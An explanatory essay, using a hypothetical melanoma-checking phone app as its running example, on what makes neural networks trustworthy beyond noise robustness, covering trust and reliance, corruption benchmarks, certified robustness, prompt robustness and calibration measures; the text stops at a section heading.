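# What makes a neural network trustworthy besides robustness to noise, and why it is hard to explain to casual users

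## What it means to trust a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the correct answers on a large set of examples. Neural networks sort photographs, transcribe speech, draft text and flag possible disease. Because no programmer wrote the rules, even an expert usually cannot tell from the program itself when its output will be right. People who use a network need some other reason to rely on it, and researchers who study the trustworthiness of neural networks try to work out what that reason could be.

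Engineers have often judged a neural network's trustworthiness by its robustness to noise. They change the input slightly, for instance by adding grain to a photograph, and check whether the output stays the same. But a network can pass this test by giving the same wrong answer each time, which doesn't help someone deciding whether to act on it.

### From a photograph to an answer

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a phone app checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The app turns each photograph into a grid of numbers, and the network's layers transform these into one raw score for each class, here "melanoma" and "harmless". A last step called softmax converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of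 the results. If "harmless" gets a raw score of 2.0 and "melanoma" gets 0.4, softmax gives 0.83 and 0.17. The app displays "harmless", the class with the larger number, and reports 0.83 as its confidence. This calculation does not guarantee that 83 out of 100 answers given with this confidence are right.

The maker also has to choose a cut-off. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) compared a real mole app, SkinVision, with hospital devices at the University Hospital of Basel. One of those devices gives each lesion a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated anything above 0.5 as suspicious. If the maker of the invented app instead sent everybody with a melanoma score above 0.1 to a doctor, the same network would lead to the opposite advice for the photograph that scored 0.17.

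Test accuracy is the figure that makers most often publish. Developers hold back some examples with known answers, run the trained network on them and count the share it gets right. If the mole app's maker reports 90%, that figure combines two kinds of error that doctors measure separately. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it clears. The review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* gives both for DermaSensor, a device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2024 for use by primary care doctors. Its sensitivity in the main trial was 95.5% and its specificity was between 20.7% and 32.5%, so it flagged nearly every cancer but also at least two thirds of the harmless lesions. Accuracy is even more misleading when a disease is rare. The Basel study covered 1,204 lesions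 and confirmed six melanomas. A program that labeled every lesion harmless would have scored above 99% and missed all six.

A test result also carries over to real use only if the test resembles real use. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a model that reached 92% accuracy on a public set of 1,000 images, split at random into training and test portions. This result doesn't show how well the model would do on images from other sources or in groups where melanoma is rarer. In the studies covered by the systematic review *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, clinicians chose the lesions and took the pictures, whereas phone users do both themselves. According to *From ABCD to AI*, apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% often struggle to reach 80% when laypeople use them, because of the poor lighting, weak cameras and cluttered backgrounds of home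 photography.

The Basel figures broadly fit this pattern. Earlier studies had put SkinVision's sensitivity at 95.1% and its specificity at 78.3%. In Basel the app flagged 224 lesions, and the dermatologists flagged nine. The app caught five of the six melanomas confirmed by laboratory examination of the tissue, and cleared 60% of the other lesions examined there. Its sensitivity fell to 41% and its specificity rose to 83% when it was compared with the combined judgement of the dermatologists and two imaging devices. The results differ partly because doctors send a lesion to the laboratory only when it already looks suspicious, so the laboratory sample contains harder cases. Even a hospital therefore has to decide what counts as the correct answer before it can state how accurate an app is.

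### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an attitude, a behaviour and sometimes a quality of the thing trusted. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated machines, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or cancelling a doctor's appointment after a health app displays "harmless". Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, and of the people who run it, that justify trusting it.

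In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) tie trustworthiness to a particular commitment, which they call a contract. A network is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it. The mole app could be trustworthy for sorting well-lit photographs of pale skin but not for keeping them private. They add that trust requires a perceived risk. Someone who photographs a freckle for fun, already sure that it is a freckle, sees no risk and so is not trusting the app.

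Each of the three can occur without the other two:

- Trust alone: a man has heard friends praise a mole app that in fact misses half of all melanomas. He would gladly depend on it but has never got round to taking a picture. Lee and See describe a similar gap among operators who trust an automatic system and have no time to engage it.
- Trustworthiness alone: a mole app performs well in every clinic that tests it, and a woman who has heard nothing good about such apps deletes it unused. Some paper-mill operators, in an example from Lee and See, likewise rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of the machines at risk.
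- Reliance alone: a patient facing a four-month wait for a dermatologist acts on the output of a bad app that she thinks is bad, because she has nothing else to go on.

Downloads and hours of use measure how much people rely on a neural network, but people can rely on one without trusting it, because they are short of time or because others use it. Philosophers dispute whether "trust" is the right word for an attitude towards a machine. Whichever side is right, designers have to distinguish users' attitude towards a network from their reliance on it.

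### Relying too much and relying too little

Trust is appropriate when it rises and falls with how well the system performs. Many researchers call this "calibrated trust", but "appropriate trust" is less ambiguous because engineers use "calibration" for a property of a network's confidence.

When people trust a system beyond what it can do, they tend to rely on it too much, which Lee and See call misuse. In their best-known example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Someone who trusts a mole app too much can be falsely reassured. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk, and a user who accepts such a rating may put off treatment. A user who acts on a false alarm can also lose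 healthy skin to a needless operation.

When people trust a system less than its abilities warrant, they ignore good output, which Lee and See call disuse. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch study of a skin cancer app offered to the public. Patients with a low-risk result from the app had twice as many medical claims for harmless skin lesions, which suggests that the result did not reassure them. Some of that excess may arise because people who use such an app are already worried about their skin. Their caution is also hard to call a mistake without knowing how good the app was. If an app misses one melanoma in six, as SkinVision did in Basel, a second opinion after a low-risk result is reasonable.

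Matching overall trust to overall performance is not enough. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. Someone who would rate their trust at seven out of ten both for an app that is right 60% of the time and for one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. They also add specificity, which here has nothing to do with the medical term and means that trust should attach to particular functions of a system. A user with specific trust might accept the app's output on a flat brown mole but disregard it on a mole under a fingernail.

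Appropriate trust therefore includes a good deal of distrust. Jacovi and colleagues argue that a network trustworthy for every relevant contract may be prohibitively hard to build, and that distrusting an imperfect network in the right places lets people use it.

### What users see

Nobody perceives trustworthiness directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) builds its trustworthiness assessment model around this fact, separating a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's estimate of it. People form this estimate from cues, which can be any evidence they might use, such as a published accuracy figure, a strange output, a company logo or a colleague's opinion.

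In Schlicker and colleagues' model, actual trustworthiness depends on a person's own standards and circumstances. They imagine two doctors who each ask whether a diagnostic system would do better than they would. A novice might accept 85% accuracy, while an expert might require 95%. In another example, two people use the same melanoma detector, which is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. Both want 90% accuracy, so the detector meets the standard for the person with light skin but not for the person with dark skin.

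How closely perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness depends on four conditions. Two concern the system. A cue must be relevant, meaning that it varies with trustworthiness, and available, which details of the training data seldom are. The other two concern the user, who must detect the cue and weigh it properly. Users can miss an accuracy figure that is behind a faint link. A user who reads "95% sensitivity" as "95% of alarms are real" has detected the cue but misused it.

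Some of the most visible cues are not relevant. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls these prominent irrelevant cues, and *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) gives interface design as an example of a cue only loosely tied to a system's quality. In the Basel study, the researchers withheld the app's results from the patients because so many were false alarms, yet 36% of the high-risk patients and 49% of the melanoma patients rated the app as trustworthy. They must have based those ratings on something other than how the app had performed on their own moles.

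Users can reason well and still misjudge how far to trust a system. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment, which matches the system, from a justified one, which makes proper use of the available cues. Suppose that the mole app fails on one model of phone and its maker has published nothing about the failure. An owner of that phone who weighs all the published evidence sensibly will still trust the app too much, and would need to be told about the failure to correct that.

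### Warranted trust

A person can also have the right level of trust in a system for the wrong reason. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Their example is a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. Polish and performance often go together because a large budget pays for both, but neither causes the other. Even if the model turns out to be as good as the user expects, the trust is unwarranted because it came from the interface.

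Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a model, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. If an update to the mole app damaged the network but left the screens unchanged, trust that came from the screens would stay the same.

In their account, warranted trust can come from two sources. Intrinsic trust comes from following the system's reasoning and finding that it matches one's idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's record, as with a doctor known for correct diagnoses. A layperson has little access to intrinsic trust on an expert task, because someone who doesn't know how to recognise a melanoma cannot judge whether the network's reasoning was sensible, however simple the explanation. Laypeople therefore have to rely mainly on the record, which other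 people usually keep.

### The casual user and the mole app

A casual user is someone who uses a network's answers without training in machine learning or access to its test data. Most people who download a mole-checking app are casual users. Unlike the developers, they have no labelled photographs to test it on. They rarely learn whether its answers were correct, because generally no one examines a mole that the app has cleared. They also have few trials, perhaps a dozen moles over several years.

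Testing an app on a few moles reveals little about its accuracy. Suppose a careful user tries it on five moles that a dermatologist has already examined. An app that is right 90% of the time will get all five right in 59% of such trials, and one that is right only 70% of the time will do so in 17%, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the app is the more accurate one. The five moles will probably include no melanoma, so the trial cannot show how often the app misses cancer. The Basel hospital had far more data and still could not measure this precisely. Five of six melanomas were caught, which gives a standard 95% interval for the detection rate of about 36% to above 99%.

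The casual user's decision is also narrower than the one that test figures address. As Schlicker and colleagues point out, an end user must judge the system in general and must then decide whether the output on the screen belongs to, say, the 5% that are wrong. Somebody looking at "harmless, 83%" might want to know:

- When the app displays 83%, how often is it right?
- Would a second photograph, in different light or at another angle, give the same result? Would the same photograph?
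- When the app is wrong, does it more often miss a melanoma or raise a false alarm?
- Are there kinds of mole or skin on which it does badly, and could I recognise them?
- Did anyone test it on people like me, who took the pictures with their own phones?
- Is it better than what I would do otherwise, which is to look at the mole myself or ask my doctor?
- Who checked the maker's figures, who answers for a mistake, and where do my photographs go?

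The maker's 90% figure is relevant to several of these questions but doesn't fully answer any of them. The last group of questions concerns matters outside the network, and real apps often leave them unanswered. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* cites an analysis of 41 dermatology apps that use AI. None had FDA approval, only a few included input from clinicians, and the analysis also found problems with how the apps handled users' data.

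## Invariance to noise and perturbations

When an engineer tests the mole app's robustness by slightly changing a photograph, the change counts as a perturbation only if the correct answer should stay the same. Grain, blur and slight dimming qualify because they don't change whether the mole is a melanoma. A network is invariant to a perturbation if the perturbation doesn't change its output.

### Invariance within a radius

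Engineers make "a little" exact by treating a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, 150,528 in all. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and image files usually store it in steps of 1/255, or one grey level.

Engineers usually measure the distance between two photographs in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. If f(x) is the network's answer to photograph x, the network is invariant within radius r around x when f(x′) = f(x) for every photograph x′ within distance r of x.

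Unlike this definition, robust accuracy takes the correct answer into account. It is the share of test inputs for which the network answers correctly on both the input itself and every variant within a stated radius, so it can never exceed ordinary accuracy, which researchers in this field call clean accuracy.

Nobody can try every variant, so testers run programs called attacks, which search within the radius for a variant that the network gets wrong. If the attacks find none, they count the input as robust. A published figure is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robustness, and a better attack can lower the figure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

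The best-known public leaderboard, RobustBench, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One of its tables includes a normally trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. For every picture the network labelled correctly, the attacks found a small change that made the network mislabel it.

### Accuracy under common corruptions

Most bad photographs come from dim light and shaky hands, not from an attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test for such cases called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each has five levels of severity, so every photograph yields 75 corrupted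 versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the test should show how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

The score adjusts for difficulty because fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. For each corruption, the tester adds up the network's error rates at the five severities and divides the sum by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If a network's five error rates under fog add up to 165 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 275, the network's corruption error for fog is 60%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower scores are better.

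A network can score well here just by being more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also subtract each network's error on clean images before dividing, which isolates the accuracy lost to corruption. On this relative measure, they found negligible change from AlexNet to the later, much more accurate ResNets.

They also built ImageNet-P, a test of invariance alone, from short sequences in which a picture gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways. Its basic measure is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the network's answer changes. If the answer changes at 3 of 30 steps, the flip probability is 10%, whether or not the answers were right.

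### Random noise, worst-case perturbation and distribution shift

ImageNet-C measures a network's average performance on images damaged without regard to that network. Robust accuracy measures performance when an attacker makes the most harmful change they can find for that network and each input. The two can differ enormously, as a very simple network shows. Suppose it multiplies each of the image's 150,528 values by either +1 or −1, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. An attacker who shifts every value by one grey level in the direction that raises the sum will raise it by 150,528 levels. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by only about 388 levels, the square root of 150,528. The attack moves the sum nearly 400 times as far, although both altered images look almost the same as the original.

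Real networks are more complicated but have the same weakness. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. A high score under noise is therefore weak evidence that a network can withstand an adversary.

Distribution shift is a change in the whole population of inputs. A mole app trained on photographs from one hospital faces such a shift when people in another country use it, with different phones, skin types and moles. The new photographs have no originals to compare them with, so testers cannot test for invariance and have to collect new photographs and find out the correct answers. The report on *DINOv3* (2025), a general-purpose image network from Meta, therefore lists several test sets besides ImageNet-C, including a new version of ImageNet,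 a set of sketches and a set of photographs chosen to be difficult.

Real use often mixes these conditions. Skin apps can do worse when laypeople use them than their makers claim, both because the lighting is poor (a corruption) and because laypeople choose which moles to photograph (a shift). A maker who tested only with artificial blur and grain would miss the second cause.

### Why engineers adopted these measures

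In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) base their idea of trustworthiness on practice in the car and aircraft industries. Before a sale, the manufacturer must demonstrate to an authority that the product behaves correctly. Afterwards, investigators must be able to explain any unexpected behaviour. They sum this up as "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation" and name robustness to input perturbations as an important low-level requirement for certification.

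Robustness suits certification because engineers can state it mathematically. A verification program can take a network and the claim "the answer does not change within this radius" and return either a proof or a counterexample, although Huang and colleagues note that exact methods worked only on small networks. Engineers can't state the claim "the app recognises melanoma" mathematically because nobody has a formula for what a melanoma looks like, which is why the app needs a neural network.

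Testing robustness also requires little labeling. A blurred copy of a photograph has the same correct answer as the original, so a dermatologist's diagnosis of one photograph can supply the answer for 75 test pictures. Flip probability can be computed without a diagnosis because it measures only how often the network's prediction changes.

One reason Hendrycks and Dietterich give for wanting stable predictions is that erratic ones undermine users' trust. This is plausible, but it concerns users' attitude toward the network. A network that stops being erratic may gain their trust without becoming more accurate, and that trust would be unwarranted.

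### Image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Engineers usually raise robust accuracy through adversarial training, which means attacking the network while it learns and training it on the altered images with their correct labels. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust ImageNet model labelled 78.80% of clean images correctly, and 62.12% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to four grey levels. The best ordinary model labelled 91.0% of clean images correctly.

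Some of that gap arises because the top-ranked ordinary models have better designs and more training data. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, or the closest standard design, and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points. At least one robust model slightly outperformed its ordinary counterpart, and the loss has shrunk over the years. Researchers still disagree about whether better training could remove it or whether some loss is unavoidable.

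The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard doesn't show how robust the strongest image networks of 2026 are. ImageNet-C is older but still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) combines it with two later sets, one with ten new corruptions and one with 12 that imitate effects in three-dimensional scenes. According to the DINOv3 report, DINOv3 was the most robust to ImageNet-C corruptions of the models compared. However, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), researchers have studied the effects of everyday perturbations on large general-purpose image networks less than the effects of attacks. Tests with everyday perturbations would be more useful to casual users.

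### A certified radius in numbers

An attack that fails proves little, because a better one might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a certain radius can change the answer. Randomized smoothing, the technique that Cohen and colleagues analysed, produces such certificates for networks of any size. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise to each. The noise follows the bell curve, with a standard deviation σ that the maker chooses.
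2. Run the network on every copy and take the most frequent answer. The procedure as a whole is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to its answers only.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the network gives this answer to a noisy copy. The bound allows for bad luck in the sample.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

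The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and 99% into 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. To be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.99, the maker could test 688 noisy copies and would need the same answer on all of them.

The formula rests on a worst-case argument. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may cross into the region where the network gives a different answer. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network, among all those that fit the measured p, would have the most copies cross. Its two answers meet at a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's move, and the share of copies that keep the original answer is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability.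 In the example, this share is 99% at distance 0, about 91% at 0.5, 63% at 1.0 and 50% at 1.16. Below 1.16, the original answer therefore keeps its majority for every network that fits the measured p. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

A radius of 1.16 is very small for a photograph. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each moves by 1.16 divided by 388 (the square root of 150,528), which is about 0.003, or three quarters of one grey level in 255. If the attacker changes only 100 values, each can move by about 30 grey levels. The radius is too small to turn even one pixel from black to white, since that changes three values by 1 each, a distance of about 1.73.

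Certification also lowers accuracy and takes a lot of computation. The noise is far stronger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it moves a typical value by more than 100 grey levels, and the network still has to recognise the mole. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the clean accuracy of smoothed ImageNet classifiers fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image.

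### What the mole app's user could do with the radius

Suppose the app displays "harmless, certified radius 1.16". A user might reasonably want to know whether a second photograph would give the same result. The certificate doesn't guarantee that it would, because two photographs of the same mole differ by far more than 1.16. Brightening the whole picture by one hundredth of the full range moves it a distance of 3.9, and turning the phone slightly changes pixel values all over the picture.

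The user might also take the certificate to mean that "harmless" is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue against this reading in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate shows how close the nearest picture with a different answer could be, and a wrong answer can receive one as easily as a right answer. Even a picture that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate. They also worry that "certified" and "guaranteed" suggest more security than the mathematics provides. A layperson who sees "certified" next to "harmless" could easily think that a medical authority had approved the result.

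Comparing radii would not help much either. A user with two moles might worry more about the one with the smaller radius, but Cullen and colleagues call such rankings a heuristic without theoretical backing. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information that someone can act on. The mole app could therefore request another photograph or recommend a doctor whenever smoothing produces no clear majority, which would help the user without showing them the radius.

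### Rewording a prompt

Distances between pixels have no good counterpart in text, where one added "not" can reverse the meaning. For language models, testers therefore use rephrasing as the perturbation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define prompt robustness for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They run the agent on a set of tasks, run it again on rephrased versions and calculate

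prompt robustness = min(accuracy on rephrased prompts ÷ accuracy on original prompts, 1).

For each task, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, write five versions with the same meaning. One of their examples of rephrasing is "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". An agent's score is its completion rate on the rephrased tasks divided by its rate on the original ones, so an agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the rephrased ones scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better on the rephrased tasks.

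Current agents still react to such differences, and Rabanser and colleagues found that the extent varies substantially between models. Their rephrased prompts may understate the problem, since customers also make typing errors, leave out details and mix two requests in one message.

The ratio has two weaknesses that matter to a user. One is that it doesn't show how accurate the model is. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly in both the original and the rephrased wording scores a perfect 1, while a model that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. A user who needs correct answers would choose the second model, which is right about four times as often even on the rephrased questions.

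The ratio also compares averages, so changes on individual tasks can cancel out. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks in the original wording and the other 50 after rephrasing. Its accuracy is 50% both times and its score is 1, although rephrasing changed the outcome of every task. A tester would have to compare the results task by task to detect this, as the flip probability does for pictures.

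### Steady answers that are wrong

The extreme case of invariance is a network that always gives the same answer, so its flip probability is zero. In Cohen and colleagues' formula, the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1, which happens only if the network gives one answer to practically every possible input. Cullen and colleagues describe a similar classifier that always gives the same class with a probability of 0.75. It receives a certificate for every input but has low accuracy.

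Robust accuracy usually exposes such a network because it counts only correct predictions, but it fails to when one class is rare. A program that labelled every lesion in the Basel study harmless would keep its near-perfect accuracy at any radius while missing every melanoma.

A more realistic network gives different answers for different inputs but is consistently wrong about some of them. Suppose the mole app learned mostly from brown melanomas and labels pink ones harmless. If the network is robust, a user with a pink melanoma will get "harmless" whether she takes the photo in the bathroom, in the garden or with a slightly shaky hand. She may well take the repeated answer as confirmation, although the network is making the same mistake each time. An unstable network would at least have given her conflicting answers, and so a reason to see a doctor.

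Adversarial training doesn't make neural networks classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust classifiers disagreed. One might favour "lion", for example, and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures generated to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85% to 87% of the time.

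This result is partly due to the test's design. Because the two classifiers always disagreed, each human choice matched exactly one of them, so the average over all four had to be about 50%. The test could only have shown that one classifier was much closer to people than the rest, and none was. Results from 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are stronger evidence. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were unusually hard.

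### Small changes that alter the correct answer

Invariance is desirable only if the correct answer stays the same. Distance in pixel values is a crude substitute for meaning, yet engineers usually assume that every picture within the radius has the same correct answer. In 2019 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues described what they called excessive invariance, in which a network's answer stays the same although the content of the picture has changed. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the correct label, according to human judges, but not the answers of robust networks. They concluded that defences against ordinary attacks can make this failure worse.

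The mole app's certified radius of 1.16 covers any change of up to about 30 grey levels in 100 values. A new, faint dark speck in a mole could be that small. The certificate guarantees that the app will ignore such a speck, even if a dermatologist would treat it as a warning sign. A larger radius would make the app look more robust, but it would also cover more of these specks.

The same problem arises with text. Questions about a 5 mg dose and a 50 mg dose can differ by only one character, yet the right answers may be opposites. A tester who added random typos and rewarded a model for keeping its answers unchanged would sometimes reward it for ignoring a change in the dose.

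Corruption tests can go wrong in this way too. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object, but ImageNet-C counts the original label as correct at every severity. If fog completely hides a bird, a sensible answer would be that the object can't be identified. A classifier limited to the 1,000 classes can't give that answer, so it scores best by guessing the bird from the background.

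### The same answer with a different explanation

A network's answer can also stay the same while the apparent reason for it changes. Many tools explain an image classifier's answer with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the score. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had labelled correctly and randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by eight grey levels. For each of the three kinds of map they tried, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were the same before and after the change.

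Deliberate changes to an image could steer the explanation. In one photograph, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck". In their medical example, a doctor uses the highlighted part of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. If the explanation for an almost identical image would highlight a different spot, the doctor has little reason to prefer either spot, even though the network labels both images malignant.

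They note that each map correctly shows which pixels the network was sensitive to at that exact input, and that this sensitivity changes from one input to the next. The networks and maps in these tests are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The experiment still shows why certification and explanation, the two parts of Huang and colleagues' formula, need separate tests, because a certificate for the label doesn't cover the reasons shown with it.

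### Where robustness is necessary

Defenders of robustness testing can accept all of these cases and still argue that robustness is necessary in some uses, though never sufficient, just as a bridge must withstand wind and also reach the other bank. They are right, but the kind of robustness a network needs depends on what could go wrong in its use.

Worst-case robustness is necessary where somebody gains by fooling the network. Spam filters, malware detectors, border face recognition and filters for forbidden images all face attackers who will search for a change that works. But a high score against small pixel changes is only a start, because attackers aren't limited to the radius that was tested. Cullen and colleagues point out that traditional certificates are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture, and that some attackers tamper with a network during its training.

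Robustness to common corruptions is necessary where nobody controls the conditions, such as when a driver-assistance system has to recognise pedestrians in fog or a speech recogniser has to work in a noisy kitchen. Prompt robustness is necessary where people phrase requests in their own words and no one checks the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues contrast coding assistants, whose work a programmer reviews, with customer-service chatbots, whose output is the final action. A programmer who gets a poor answer can rephrase the request, but a customer whose refund depends on a choice of words may never find out that another wording would have worked.

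For the mole app, protection against attackers is a low priority. Users want the truth about their own skin and have no motive to doctor the photograph, unless an insurer starts paying out based on the result. Adversarial training could also make the app less accurate on unaltered photographs for every user, with almost no benefit if nobody attacks it. Bunzel suggests that losing two percentage points of accuracy might be acceptable as insurance, while losing ten could make a model unusable.

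The mole app needs to be robust to dim light, blur and cheap cameras because people will use it at home. If it is, its maker can expect it to miss about as many melanomas in a badly lit bathroom as in a clinic. But a user who gets a "harmless" result still can't tell whether it is one of the misses.

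## Measures of whether a network's confidence is deserved

The confidence shown beside an answer can help a user decide whether to believe it, provided that high-confidence answers are mostly right and low-confidence answers are mostly wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model gives its errors low confidence, users know which answers to check, but if the other gives every answer the same confidence, they can't tell its errors from its correct answers.

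### Scoring ten answers

Suppose the mole app assessed ten moles that a dermatologist then examined, and it was right about seven. Its confidence was 0.9 for six of its answers and 0.6 for the other four.

| Number of answers | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 | 0.32 |
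| 2 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 | 0.72 |

A network is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are right. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the most common measure of how far a network falls short of this is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

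ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

In the 0.9 bin, five of six answers were right, which is 83%, so the gap is about 0.067. In the 0.6 bin, two of four were right, so the gap is 0.10. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the ten answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08. The app is overconfident in both bins.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in ten pairs, the two tie in nine, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in two, so the AUROC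 is (10 + 4.5) ÷ 21, or 0.69. Chance would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines both qualities. For each answer, the tester sets y to 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, then squares the difference between the confidence c and y. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The squares in the table add up to 1.90, so the Brier score is 0.19.

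Its great advantage is that a network can't improve its expected score by misreporting. If the true probability of being right is p and the network reports c, the expected squared error is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The last term is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so a network gets the best score by reporting p. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule. The other term, p(1 − p), depends on how uncertain the answers are. It is largest when p is one half and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so a network also gets a better Brier score if it separates sure cases from doubtful ones.

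Ten answers are far too few to judge a real app. Even an app that is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence would get exactly two of four right in about a third of such trials, so the gap in the lower bin could easily be bad luck. ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins. Suppose a network gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.6 and gets them all right, and gives the other half with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 40% of them right. If one wide bin holds all the answers, the mean confidence is 0.7, the accuracy is 70% and the ECE is zero, but if each half has its own bin, the ECE is 0.4.

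### The forecaster who always gives the same number

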